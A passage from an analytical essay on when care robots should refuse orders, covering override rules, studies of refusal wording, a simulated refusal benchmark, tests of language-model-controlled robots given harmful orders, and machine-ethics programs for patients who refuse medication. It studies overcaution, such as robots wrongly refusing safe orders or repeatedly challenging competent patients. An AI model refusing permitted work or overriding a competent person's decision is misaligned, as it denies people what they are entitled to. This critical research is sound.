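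The request for water is feasible, safe and proper, but the robot refuses because someone else needs its help more. Slavkovik and colleagues call this reason "priority" and place it under their efficiency check, which users may override in an emergency. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they group this example with cases in which obeying would cause direct serious harm, and say that the person should then have no choice. If the man who wants water is choking on a tablet, he has an emergency of his own, so he could override the refusal under the efficiency rule but not under the stricter one.

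For ordinary thirst, the stricter rule is clearly better. The man may not be able to see the other patient, and he shouldn't be able to pull the robot away by insisting. But a nurse who takes over the resuscitation should be able to send the robot for the water, because she removes the reason for the refusal, much like the person who promised to catch the Nao. The robot has to distinguish someone who brings a new fact from someone who only repeats the order, and know whose claims to accept.

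The robot also has to be careful about what reasons it gives for refusing. It can tell the thirsty man that somebody needs urgent help, but he has no right to the other patient's name or diagnosis. A nurse needs the details, partly because the robot may have mistaken a loose electrode for a stopped heart.

### When the user is the one at risk

The other example in the group with no override is a robot guide dog. Its blind owner tells it to go when the pedestrian light turns green, but it refuses because a driver is running the red light. Slavkovik and colleagues say the owner should not be able to force it to move. This conflicts with their table, in which users can override refusals made for their own safety, and with a later passage that defends such overrides for anyone who issues a command.

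One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the person knows about the danger. The blind owner does not know the car is there, so his order is not a decision to risk being hit. The man with the tremor knows that tea can scald him. Another example in the paper is a robot that refuses to bring its alcoholic owner a beer, a case researchers have also polled the public about. The owner knows the risk, although addiction makes it less clear how free his choice is.

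Slavkovik and colleagues don't state such a condition, and adding it would require the robot to establish that the person had understood its warning, which is one part of assessing decision-making capacity. The robot could repeat the warning and ask for confirmation, but a confused patient can say yes without understanding it.

### A doctor's order and an unwilling patient

Suppose a doctor orders a robot to inject a sedative into a patient who has said she does not want it. Researchers have asked the public to judge robots that forcibly medicate people. The override table gives no single answer in this case because it does not specify whether the "user" is the doctor or the patient.

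Slavkovik and colleagues mostly use "user" to mean the person who gives the command. The doctor is therefore the user, and the patient is part of the "environment", along with everyone else the robot might hurt. If the robot refuses because the injection could injure the patient, the doctor cannot override the refusal.

The patient could just as naturally be called the user, since the robot is there to care for her. The user could then override a refusal made for her safety. But users were allowed to override such refusals because people may accept risks to themselves, so the patient would have that power, and the doctor could not accept the risk for her merely by giving the order.

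The paper switches between these meanings. Its example of a user who accepts a danger to himself is a surgeon who wants to take a risky approach that his robot refuses, but the danger there is to the patient.

If the sedative is medically safe, the robot's only objection is the patient's refusal. That objection is moral or legal, so the table lets the doctor override it if she argues her case and accepts liability. The robot would then protect an unwilling patient from a dangerous injection but not from a safe one. This would be wrong if the patient has decision-making capacity, because such a patient has the right to refuse even a safe drug.

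Designers could avoid the problem by treating the patient as a third party, so that nobody else's order could replace the patient's consent. The law may allow treatment against the wishes of a patient who lacks decision-making capacity. But the justification would come from an assessment of the patient, not from the doctor's rank or willingness to take the blame.

### How to word a refusal

Designers also have to decide how the robot should say no. Briggs and colleagues report an experiment in which 58 American adults watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two people a board game. After one player left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper either asked mildly whether the player should really be requesting this or rebuked the player, calling the request wrong.

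Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh for someone who only wanted a hint, and they liked the robot less after seeing it. There was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild in the wallet case, but the question did not significantly reduce how much they liked the robot. Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure how serious a request is should use the milder wording, at least if the aim is to be liked.

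For a robot on a ward, stopping an overdose matters more than being liked. Briggs and colleagues cite research showing that very polite wording is less persuasive than direct wording in healthcare, and they expect refusals under time pressure to work only if they are brief. A robot could say "That is ten times the usual dose," which is brief and direct and does not accuse the doctor of anything.

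Asking a question instead of refusing can backfire too. Briggs and colleagues refer to evidence that a robot that asks someone to clarify an improper order may have a bad influence on that person and on bystanders. Suppose there are two Mr Khans on the ward and a doctor orders the huge dose for "Mr Khan". A robot that asked which one he meant would seem ready to give it to either, so the sensible course is to query the dose before the name. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) presents a method for handling orders that are both ambiguous and morally problematic. Participants in its experiment perceived the robot as more intelligent when it used the method.

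People sometimes back down when a robot objects. In an earlier experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, participants told a Nao robot to knock over towers of soda cans, one of which it had just built. The robot protested when they chose that tower and showed signs of distress if they persisted, but it gave in after three repeated requests. Nearly all the participants who faced the protest while other towers were still standing sent the robot to another tower first. Most of those who came back to the robot's own tower tried again, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot would have given in.

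Briggs and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that robots can dissuade people from doing wrong. But an operator was controlling the robot, and only a pile of cans was at stake. If people give way to a robot over cans, they may also give way when it wrongly refuses to deliver a drug that a patient needs.

### A simulated test of refusal

A robot needs to refuse often enough to prevent accidents, but not so often that it becomes useless. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) studies this balance with a simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark. A simulated person gives the robot a series of orders, some of them risky. The robot receives an estimate of the risk, with random error added, and figures for the person's mood and trust. It can then obey, ask for clarification, propose an alternative without refusing, or refuse in one of four ways: bluntly,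 with a neutral explanation, with an expression of concern, or while offering a safer alternative.

The person's trust is a number that the program updates after each step:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + a (if the outcome was safe) − b (if there was an accident) + c (if the robot explained a refusal)

The constant λ makes trust fade over time, and a, b and c set how strongly each event affects it.

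Kuzmenko and Shvai first tried fixed rules. When the robot obeyed every order, 70.2% of risky orders ended in an accident. Refusing whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed limit reduced this to 25.8%, and two rules that also used social information did about as well. They then trained four versions of a robot by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. The reward gave the most weight to safety, then to progress on the task, then to the person's reactions. One version had only this training, and another also had a memory of earlier steps. A third used "masking", which removes the option to obey when the risk is high. The fourth was penalised for exceeding a set limit on accidents.

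The first figure in each table cell comes from simulated people like those in training. The second comes from a stress test with unfamiliar personalities and disturbances such as less accurate risk estimates.

| Version | Risky orders ending in an accident | Refusals per episode | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.7% / 9.9% | 14.2 / 27.9 | 0.94 / 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9% / 11.4% | 16.6 / 25.5 | 0.97 / 0.56 |
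| Masking | 1.3% / 8.3% | 15.6 / 31.2 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
| Accident budget | 1.5% / 8.9% | 16.9 / 30.1 | 0.97 / 0.46 |

All four versions did far better than the fixed rules, but their performance dropped sharply in the stress test. Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their summary that masking "eliminates unsafe compliance", which their own figures contradict. Masking probably fails when the robot underestimates the risk. The accident figures also leave out dangerous orders that the robot obeyed without an accident, so a robot that obeyed every risky order scored 70.2% rather than 100%.

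In Kuzmenko and Shvai's results, masking led to fewer accidents than the accident budget in both conditions and left people more trusting. These results do not support their suggestion that hospitals may want a more conservative method, such as the accident budget, even if it lowers trust.

The more useful result for hospitals is that asking for clarification and proposing alternatives reduced accidents. When Kuzmenko and Shvai stopped the basic version from doing either, its accident rate rose from 1.7% to 5.0% with familiar people and from 9.9% to 12.5% under stress. A doctor who has written 40 units of insulin instead of 4 needs a robot that asks about the number, because a flat refusal would leave the patient with no insulin. But the program builds in part of this benefit by halving the spread of the error in the robot's next risk estimate after every request for clarification, even though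 a real doctor in a hurry might just repeat the order.

### The people behind the trust scores

To base the simulated reactions on real ones, Kuzmenko and Shvai ran a vignette study with 54 people, most of them in Ukraine, with an average age of 22. Each participant read ten short stories, set in places such as hospitals, warehouses and offices, in which someone gave a robot a plainly risky order. In one, a supervisor told a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot obeyed, refused empathically by saying it was worried someone could get hurt, or refused constructively by offering to fetch a dolly.

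On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust in obedient robots at 2.84 on average, compared with 6.11 for robots that refused empathically and 6.20 for those that refused constructively. Trust differed much less between the two kinds of refusal than between refusing and obeying. Participants thought the constructive refusals were the safest and the empathic ones showed the most empathy.

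The simulated robot can refuse bluntly, but no participant rated a blunt refusal, so the study cannot show how much an explanation adds. Every order was clearly dangerous, so participants also never rated a robot that wrongly refuses a safe order, the error that would probably annoy ward staff most. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), which concerns AI that answers questions in text, raises the possibility that users take an occasional refusal for caution but repeated refusals for incompetence. If this applies to robots, the masked version, which refuses 31 times per episode under stress, could lose more trust than the simulation predicts.

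### What a simulation can show about a ward

In simulation, researchers can give a robot thousands of dangerous orders without hurting anyone and compare policies under identical conditions. Simulation can also predict physical behaviour quite well. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave harmful orders to language models controlling a two-armed robot, both in simulation and on the real machine. When the models controlled the position of the robot's grippers, they refused 19% of orders in simulation and 18% in 612 real trials. The rates differed more when the models controlled the joints directly, at 31% in simulation and 41% on the real robot. This was partly because one model often refused to use the real toaster, saying it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool, a concern it never raised in simulation.

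Simulations can also show which harmful orders to address first. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models on 270 harmful orders for a simulated hospital robot. Another language model classified an average of 54.4% of their responses as violations of medical ethics. The models were worse at refusing plausible orders, such as to ignore an alarm, than openly destructive ones. Hospitals should therefore test robots with harmful orders that sound routine.

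Sun and colleagues could check their simulation against a real robot because the simulated and real settings contained the same objects. Kuzmenko and Shvai have no real ward to check their simulated one against. Their simulated people have a level of trust but no work pressures, such as a shift to finish. A real nurse whose order the robot refuses may fetch the drug herself, ask a colleague to override the refusal, or stop using the robot.

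The scoring also simplifies what happens on a ward. The program has the true risk of each order and counts a refusal as justified if that risk passes a limit. The limit rises when the person is distrustful or in a bad mood. Kuzmenko and Shvai say that this favours refusal, but if the robot refuses only above the limit, raising it should have the opposite effect. Either way, whether a refusal counts as correct depends partly on how the person feels, even though a person's mood doesn't change the right dose of insulin. To find out how often a robot's refusals are right on a real ward, a hospital would have to record each one, have a clinician review it, and note what the staff did next.

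## What should a robot do when a patient refuses treatment?

In the standard version of the dilemma, a robot brings a prescribed drug to a competent adult, who refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later, try to persuade the patient now, or notify someone. The 80-year-old woman who refused her blood-pressure tablet fits this description if she is thinking clearly. If she has a fever, she may not be, and the robot has to respond before anyone has determined whether she is.

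### What the law asks of human carers

In England and Wales, for example, one statute, the Mental Capacity Act 2005, contains most of the rules. An adult with decision-making capacity may refuse treatment for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason. Carers must presume that she has capacity until someone establishes that she does not. They may not conclude that she lacks capacity merely because her decision seems unwise, and they must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she cannot.

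A patient lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate her choice. The test applies to one decision at one time. A patient with a fever might be able to decide whether to take a tablet but not whether to sell her house, and she might be able to decide both when her temperature falls.

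If a patient lacks capacity, carers may treat her in her best interests, after considering her wishes and any less restrictive way to achieve the same result. They may restrain her only if they reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to how likely and how serious the harm is. Threatening force counts as restraint. It is unlawful to hide a drug in the food of a patient who has capacity and has refused it. If the patient lacks capacity, staff may do this in exceptional cases, normally after a recorded discussion with the prescriber, a pharmacist and the family. The Mental Health Act 1983 separately allows doctors to treat some detained patients for mental disorder without their consent.

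These rules don't stop a carer from asking again or explaining what a drug is for, and a robot could do the same, although at some point persuasion becomes pressure. Anything the robot did that the patient resisted would be harder to justify legally. The 2005 Act protects carers who have taken reasonable steps to establish whether the patient has capacity and who reasonably believe that she lacks it. It is hard to see how a robot could hold such a belief, so a member of staff would have to form it before the robot acted.

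### Learning a rule from four cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson did much of the early work on programming machines to handle this dilemma. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes two programs. The first, Jeremy, followed Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action produces the greatest net pleasure. For each person affected, it multiplied a pleasure score between −2 and 2 by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and added up the results. The researchers stopped using the theory because it could justify killing one person to save five.

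They preferred the view of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. The second program, MedEthEx, uses a learned rule instead. It advises a health worker on whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

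The worker's answers to a series of questions determine each action's score on three duties. On nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably allow severe, preventable harm, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence uses the same scale for the patient's quality of life. On respect for patient autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if she doubts it. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands enough and is sufficiently free of external pressures, such as a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

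Anderson and colleagues then gave the program four cases on which they said ethicists agree. Each cell shows the score for trying again, followed by the score for accepting the refusal.

| Patient | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Patient autonomy | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +2 | Accept |
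| Refuses a drug for the symptoms of a virus because of a false rumour | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Accept |
| Refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
| Refuses safe surgery for a large growth on his face, apparently out of depression | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |

The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. For the religious patient, accepting minus trying again gives −4, −4 and +3. The program also receives each case with the two actions swapped, as an example of a wrong choice. It then uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering all the right choices and none of the wrong ones. It learned that one action is better than another if the differences in its favour meet any of these conditions:

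1. Patient autonomy is at least 3.
2. Nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and patient autonomy at least −1.
3. Nonmaleficence is at least 1 and patient autonomy at least −2.
4. Beneficence is at least 3 and patient autonomy at least −2.

A health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases: three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit, and a refusal that is or is not fully autonomous. Under this rule, the worker accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals, however much harm would follow. Of the other nine, the worker challenges seven and accepts the two in which no harm and at most a small loss of benefit would follow.

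The woman with the blood-pressure tablet was not among the training cases. If she is feverish, and missing the tablet would do her some harm but not change her quality of life, trying again scores +1, 0 and −1, and accepting her refusal scores −1, 0 and +1. The differences in favour of trying again are 2, 0 and −2, which meet the third condition, so the worker should try again. The worker has to judge at the bedside whether she is clear-headed. If she is, accepting scores +2 on patient autonomy instead of +1. That one point changes the last difference to −3, so trying again meets none of the conditions and the worker should accept her refusal.

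### A robot that reminds and reports

MedEthEx leaves the final decision to a person. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how the Andersons then put a similar principle into a Nao, the small humanoid robot that Briggs and Scheutz also used. The Nao finds the patient, brings her the drug, speaks to her and, if necessary, emails an overseer, who is usually a doctor. The doctor has told the robot when the drug is due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and how much good the drug could do and how soon that benefit would be lost.

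The robot uses these figures to recalculate, as time passes, how far each possible action satisfies or violates the three duties. It reminds the patient as soon as reminding scores better than staying silent. It notifies the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

Suppose the doctor enters a maximum harm of 2, reached 12 hours after the missed dose, and the harm rises evenly. After six hours it reaches 1. Notifying at that point scores +1 on nonmaleficence and doing nothing scores −1, which is enough under the third condition for the robot to send its email. For a vitamin tablet with a maximum harm of 0 and a maximum benefit of 1, the robot never sends the email, even if the patient keeps refusing.

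*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a later version that handles more than medicine. This eldercare robot chooses among six actions by scoring them on seven duties. When a reminder is due, reminding scores +1 on honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, so the robot reminds the patient even though this does nothing to keep its battery charged. Warning the patient scores −1 on respect for her autonomy and notifying someone else scores −2, so notifying counts as the greater intrusion. That seems right for a woman living at home whose daughter would get the message, but less so on a ward, where a nurse needs to know about refused doses anyway.

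The Nao's rule, however, drops MedEthEx's condition about whether the refusal is fully autonomous, because the robot assumes that the patient is a competent adult. According to Scientific American, the robot's principle is to challenge a decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. For the religious man with the deadly infection, MedEthEx recommends accepting his decision as final, whereas the Nao would remind him and then email his doctor.

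The change is less alarming because the Nao can only speak and send email. A doctor who learns that a dying man has refused his antibiotic can go and ask him why. But a man who has already told the doctor that he refuses the drug because of his faith would keep hearing reminders unless someone removed it from the robot's list.

### Adding and multiplying scores

A weighted sum would be simpler than a set of learned conditions. Anderson and colleagues rejected it because simple weights cannot express every relation between duties, but the Dutch program Moral Coppélia uses one. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, score an action by multiplying how far it serves each moral goal by that goal's importance and adding up the results:

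morality of an action = Σ (belief that the action serves the goal × importance of the goal)

Respect for patient autonomy matters most, followed by nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. If a robot adds up scores for these principles, a large enough benefit can still outweigh a clear refusal. The Andersons' first condition prevents this.

Moral Coppélia has a more detailed account of what makes a choice the patient's own. "Negative autonomy" is freedom from interference, a weighted sum of physical integrity, mental integrity and privacy. "Positive autonomy" is the ability to make a considered choice, and it comes from multiplying three scores between 0 and 1:

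positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Overall autonomy is the positive score multiplied by the negative score. If any of the three factors is zero, so is the result, because a patient who knows nothing about the drug cannot make a considered choice about it, even if her mind is sharp. But multiplication also turns small shortfalls into a low score. A patient who scores 0.8 on all three factors gets 0.51, although she might easily pass the legal test, which requires only that she can understand, retain, weigh and communicate well enough for the decision at hand.

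Pontier and colleagues report that the program reached the same conclusions as expert ethicists in six simulated medical cases, and that it agreed with the verdicts of Dutch health judges. In some of those verdicts, the judges allowed a patient to be coerced, for example into rehabilitation, to improve the patient's later judgement. Six cases are few for a program with so many adjustable weights. A version that predicts criminal choices had a stricter test, in which the researchers tuned it on half of the answers from 153 participants and checked it against the other half. But even if a program predicts people's choices well, it may be wrong about how a robot should act.

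### From severity to risk to action

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, start from the risk of physical harm instead of a list of duties. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A patient's illness might be "high" in severity to a degree of 0.9, for example. The robot rates severity and mental condition from 0 to 10, software converts the ratings into such degrees, and rules written by human experts combine them into a low, medium or high risk. A low risk means accepting the refusal, a medium risk means trying again later, and a high risk means trying again now. Together the rules amount to this table:

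| Severity of illness | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Medium | Accept | Try again later | Try again now |
| High | Try again later | Try again now | Try again now |

If a patient's illness is severe to a degree of 0.9 and her mental condition is bad to a degree of 0.8, the program takes the smaller figure, 0.8, and multiplies it by the experts' confidence in the rule, which is 0.9. Her risk is therefore high to a degree of 0.72, so the robot tries again now.

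Under the table, the robot never accepts a severely ill patient's refusal, however clear-headed she is. It would go back to the religious man with the infection, while MedEthEx would accept his refusal. Severity also refers to the illness, not the drug, so the robot would respond the same way whether a gravely ill, confused patient refused a vitamin tablet or insulin.

Dyoub and Lisi did look for faults of this kind. They translated the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that lets software trace every path from inputs to actions, and found no missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules. They then compared their model with a reference version discussed with medical experts and found that their model left out the long-term consequences of not taking the drug. They added that factor, but it makes a difference only for patients at low risk, so the vitamin problem remains.

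The corrected model then passed one of two numerical checks. The other required "try again later" to be true to a degree above 0.7 for a moderately ill, clear-headed patient facing moderate consequences, but it reached only 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model still has errors. Few designers of moral programs publish a failed test, and this one is a good argument for formal checking. However, the check can only compare a robot with what experts wrote down, so it would have missed the problem with vitamin tablets if the experts had never thought about them.

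### Principles that attack each other

Dyoub and Lisi also contributed to a second method, which sets out the conflict for a person to examine. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*. The program starts with "respect autonomy" and "act beneficently" as assumptions that it may keep or give up. If the patient's health is at risk, beneficence supports giving the drug, and if she refuses it, respect for her autonomy supports withholding it. Giving the drug to a patient who refuses it "attacks" respect for her autonomy, and withholding it from a patient at risk attacks beneficence.

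Without weights, the program finds two coherent positions and cannot choose between them. It can keep beneficence and give the drug, or keep respect for patient autonomy and withhold it. If the patient does not refuse, it can keep both principles and give the drug.

Baldi and colleagues deliberately give weights only to the facts of the case, not to the principles. Their patient, like the one above, is severely ill (0.9) and has reduced mental capacity (0.8). They assume a risk of 0.7 and give her refusal a weight of 0.9 because she is very reluctant. The program uses whole numbers, so these become 7 and 9. An attack has the same weight as the weakest fact behind it, so both attacks have a weight of 7.

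A user can set a budget for how much inconsistency to tolerate. With a budget of 7, the program may ignore the attacks and keep both principles, but it then supports both giving and withholding the drug, and a robot cannot do both. Baldi and colleagues compare the two actions to reach a recommendation. Withholding the drug has a weight of 9, from the refusal, and giving it has a weight of 7, from the risk, so they find a slight case for withholding it. A human operator may overrule this recommendation.

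The margin depends on the risk of 0.7 assumed for the example. Earlier in the same paper, a patient with the same severity and mental condition has a risk of 0.95. With that figure, the risk would outweigh the refusal, and the program would lean towards giving the drug.

### One patient, four recommendations

The table below compares two severely ill patients who refuse a drug that would prevent serious harm. The first has reduced mental capacity, as in the 2025 examples, and the second is clear-headed.

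| Method | Reduced mental capacity | Clear-headed |
|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Try again | Accept |
| Nao reminder robot | Remind, then notify | Remind, then notify |
| Fuzzy risk assessment | Try again now | Try again later |
| Weighted argumentation | Lean against giving the drug | Do not give it, if the risk weighs less than the refusal |

Fuzzy risk assessment and weighted argumentation answer different questions about the patient with reduced capacity, so a robot could follow both even though they seem to disagree. It would ask her again and leave the tablet in its cup. Baldi and colleagues introduce the dilemma as a choice between persuading the patient and respecting her decision, but the action in their program is giving her the drug. The law treats persuading a patient very differently from medicating her against her will, so a robot's designers should not use one label for both.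 Anderson and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding forced treatment from the options.

The approaches disagree about what to do when a clear-headed patient refuses. Only MedEthEx treats her clear-headedness as a reason to stop asking. In the fuzzy table, it only postpones the next attempt. In the argumentation program, it can lower the estimated risk, but the weight of her refusal depends on how reluctant she is. A patient who quietly says "no, thank you" might receive a weight of 5 and be overridden by a risk of 7, even though in law her refusal counts as much as a shouted one.

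### Where the scores come from

Some of the numbers are medical estimates. A doctor can say roughly how much harm a missed dose of insulin would do and how soon, much as she already does when advising a patient who has forgotten a tablet. The Nao relies on such estimates, so its inputs are the easiest of the four to defend.

Other scores also depend on unstated moral judgements. MedEthEx always scores trying again at −1 on respect for patient autonomy, as though every further conversation intruded on the patient. This is doubtful in the case of the man who refused a drug because of a false rumour. According to the training case, his doctor should accept the refusal, because the drug would do him little good. But telling him that the rumour is false would help him decide for himself, and carers in England must offer such help before they conclude that a patient lacks capacity. Scoring the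 correction of a mistake at +1 on patient autonomy instead of −1 would not be enough. The differences would be 0, 2 and 0 in favour of trying again and 0, −2 and 0 in favour of accepting. Both sets meet the second condition, so the rule would rate each action better than the other.

The learned conditions also fail if treatment could make the patient's life worse, a possibility that none of the 18 cases includes. Anderson and colleagues specify that the man who denies his cancer would live longer "relatively pain free". Suppose the chemotherapy would make him miserable, so that accepting his refusal scored +2 on beneficence and trying again scored −2. The differences in favour of trying again would then be 2, −4 and −2, which meet the third condition. Those in favour of accepting would be −2, 4 and 2, which meet the fourth, so each action again ranks as better than the other. The designers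 can add this case and have the program revise its conditions, but someone has to think of the case before a robot meets it.

### Can a robot assess capacity?

None of these programs assesses decision-making capacity. MedEthEx relies on the health worker to say whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The Nao assumes that the patient is competent. Dyoub and Lisi have the robot supply the mental-condition score but do not explain how it would obtain one. Baldi and colleagues take the score as given.

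A score for mental condition would in any case be a poor substitute for assessing whether a patient can make the decision. In 1993 the High Court in London ruled that a patient with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure hospital, could refuse to have his lower leg amputated for gangrene, because he understood what the doctors had told him and could weigh it. A robot following the fuzzy table would have tried again immediately, because his illness was severe and his mental condition was bad. Conversely, a cheerful, well-spoken woman may score highly and still be unable to remember, a minute later, what her tablet is for.

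Assessing capacity takes a conversation. A nurse explains the decision simply, asks the patient to say in her own words what would happen without the tablet, and listens to how she uses the information. The nurse may wait for a fever to pass or fetch a hearing aid. A robot that can talk could ask the same questions and record the answers. It could also report that the patient took the same tablet yesterday without complaint, since a sudden refusal may be the first sign of an infection. Somebody must still distinguish confusion from stubbornness, deafness or a wish to be left alone before concluding that she lacks capacity.

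A robot can partly solve this problem by presuming that patients have the capacity to decide about their treatment, as carers are legally required to do. But carers must also notice when the presumption no longer holds. A robot that cannot do so would let a delirious woman refuse her antibiotics every evening and would log each refusal as her decision.

### How far do ethicists agree?

The Andersons' method can learn only from cases on which ethicists agree. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because they expected more agreement there than in other fields. They took the right answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their project's ethicist, whose views they say reflect a general consensus. The program's success on the remaining 14 cases shows that four examples were enough to reconstruct one body of opinion, but it is weak evidence that the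 opinion is correct or that other ethicists share it.

Even the four training cases are disputable. The man with the facial growth has resigned himself to life as an outcast, and his doctor is convinced that he is refusing treatment because of depression. Someone who has lived with a facial difference might reply that the man has made his peace with it and the doctor has mistaken an unusual preference for an illness. The program's scores don't reflect this disagreement, because the worker has already entered +1 for a refusal that is not fully autonomous.

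Anderson and colleagues also left justice, the fourth principle of medical ethics, for later work, partly to find out whether bioethicists agree about it. A robot on a ward will soon have to consider justice, because each extra attempt to persuade one patient delays the next patient's medicine.

Scientific American sensibly argues that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. An advisory program such as MedEthEx can leave those decisions to its user, but a robot at the bedside still has to do something while a person decides. Its designers also need to know which cases ethicists disagree about. Public surveys would not identify those cases, because people can agree on an answer that ethicists would reject.

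### A nurse's rule in a robot's program

Hutler and colleagues accept much of the Andersons' method. They support teaching robots gradually from examples of moral dilemmas, and they agree that MedEthEx's rule may be right for a program that advises health workers. But they doubt that a robot should judge patient autonomy at all, so they also use the rule as an example of the wrong lesson a robot might learn from dilemmas written for people.

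A rule may well have a different effect when a robot follows it than when a nurse does. When a nurse challenges a refusal, she sits down and asks what is wrong. She may discover that the last tablet made the patient dizzy, and may end up agreeing with the patient. A robot with a few set phrases can challenge the same refusal only by repeating itself, and tiredness or embarrassment will never make it stop. If its test for whether a refusal is fully autonomous has a flaw, every robot with the same software will wrongly challenge the same kind of patient, perhaps everyone who speaks slowly after a stroke.

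Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat them than on how they ought to treat one another. Ethicists could therefore judge cases written about robots, and the program could learn a new rule from their judgments. They might decide, for example, that a robot may ask a reluctant patient once more, while a nurse may ask three times. This resolves the complaint about unsuitable examples, but the robot still could not tell whether a refusal is fully autonomous, so the new rule would have to work without that information.

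Under the Nao's rule, the robot needs to know only that the patient has not taken the drug and that the doctor has marked the dose as important. It can then tell someone who can judge her state of mind. This fits Hutler and colleagues' own view that robots should leave tasks that are too morally complex for them to trained people. It seems to me the better reply to their objection, but it works only if notifying a nurse does not imply that the refusal is invalid, and if the reminders stop once the patient has given a clear answer. A doctor who has already discussed the drug with a competent patient also needs a way to record that her refusal stands.

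The woman with the blood-pressure tablet would then need to refuse only once. The robot would not give her the tablet. It would report her refusal, along with the doctor's note about a missed dose, and a nurse would come to check whether she was feverish. If she was well and simply tired of tablets, the visit would have been unnecessary, and she would have had to explain herself twice.

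## How can agreed norms be turned into rules that a robot follows?

People can weigh the moral considerations beforehand and give the robot only the resulting rule. For example, a rule might require the robot to tell a nurse within ten minutes when a patient refuses a drug, unless a doctor has recorded that the refusal stands. Researchers call this a SLEEC rule because such rules draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. The rule contains no scores for harm or benefit, and a nurse can object to it without knowing how the robot's software works.

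Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for writing these rules in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. They do not expect to build empathy into a machine, so the robot's designers have to supply it when they work out how the robot's behaviour will affect someone.

### From principles to a first draft

Townsend and colleagues use the example of a robot that helps a woman dress at home and monitors her health. The participants first collect broad principles from moral philosophy, law, professional codes, and religious and cultural sources. Townsend and colleagues begin with the duties listed by W. D. Ross, whose theory the Andersons also preferred, and leave the duties unranked because their importance depends on where the robot works.

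Roboticists then list what the robot can do. This one can handle clothes, recognise speech, talk, call a remote support team, and control the lights and curtains. Its cameras and the woman's smart watch help it detect distress and falls. The list is needed because a rule about recognising emotions is useless for a robot that cannot recognise them.

The next step is to match the principles to the robot's capabilities. A principle such as patient autonomy is too abstract to program, so the participants replace it with a "proxy", something the robot can detect or do, such as obtaining consent. This step can change the robot as well as the rules. For example, a video call to the support team could help a woman in distress but might also show her undressed. One draft rule allows video only if she is fully dressed, and the robot can also make voice-only calls.

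Each meeting point yields a short draft rule. Lawyers, ethicists, carers, users and others ask what the rule might damage, look for conflicts between principles, and add exceptions, which Townsend and colleagues call "defeaters". A new exception can cause a new problem, so the participants then examine the revised rule. They stop when another round would not make them more confident in the rule.

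### The curtain rule

Suppose the woman tells the robot to open the curtains. The rule for this request goes through three drafts:

| Draft | What it protects | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains when she asks | Patient autonomy | Privacy, if she is undressed |
| Add: unless she is undressed, in which case leave them closed and tell her why | Privacy, and her understanding of the robot's conduct | Patient autonomy and her psychological health |
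| Add: unless she is highly distressed, in which case open them | Patient autonomy and her psychological health | Privacy |

The second exception is there because the first could upset her badly. Townsend and colleagues judge that preventing severe distress matters more than privacy in this case. They also suggest an exception for opening the curtains at night when the lights are off, since nobody outside could see her.

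The final rule is still questionable. The privacy at stake is mainly the woman's, and an adult may usually give up her own privacy. But under this rule, the robot refuses to open the curtains if she asks calmly and obeys if she becomes distressed enough. A better first exception might be for the robot to tell her that she is undressed and ask whether to open them anyway. It can already talk and recognise her answer.

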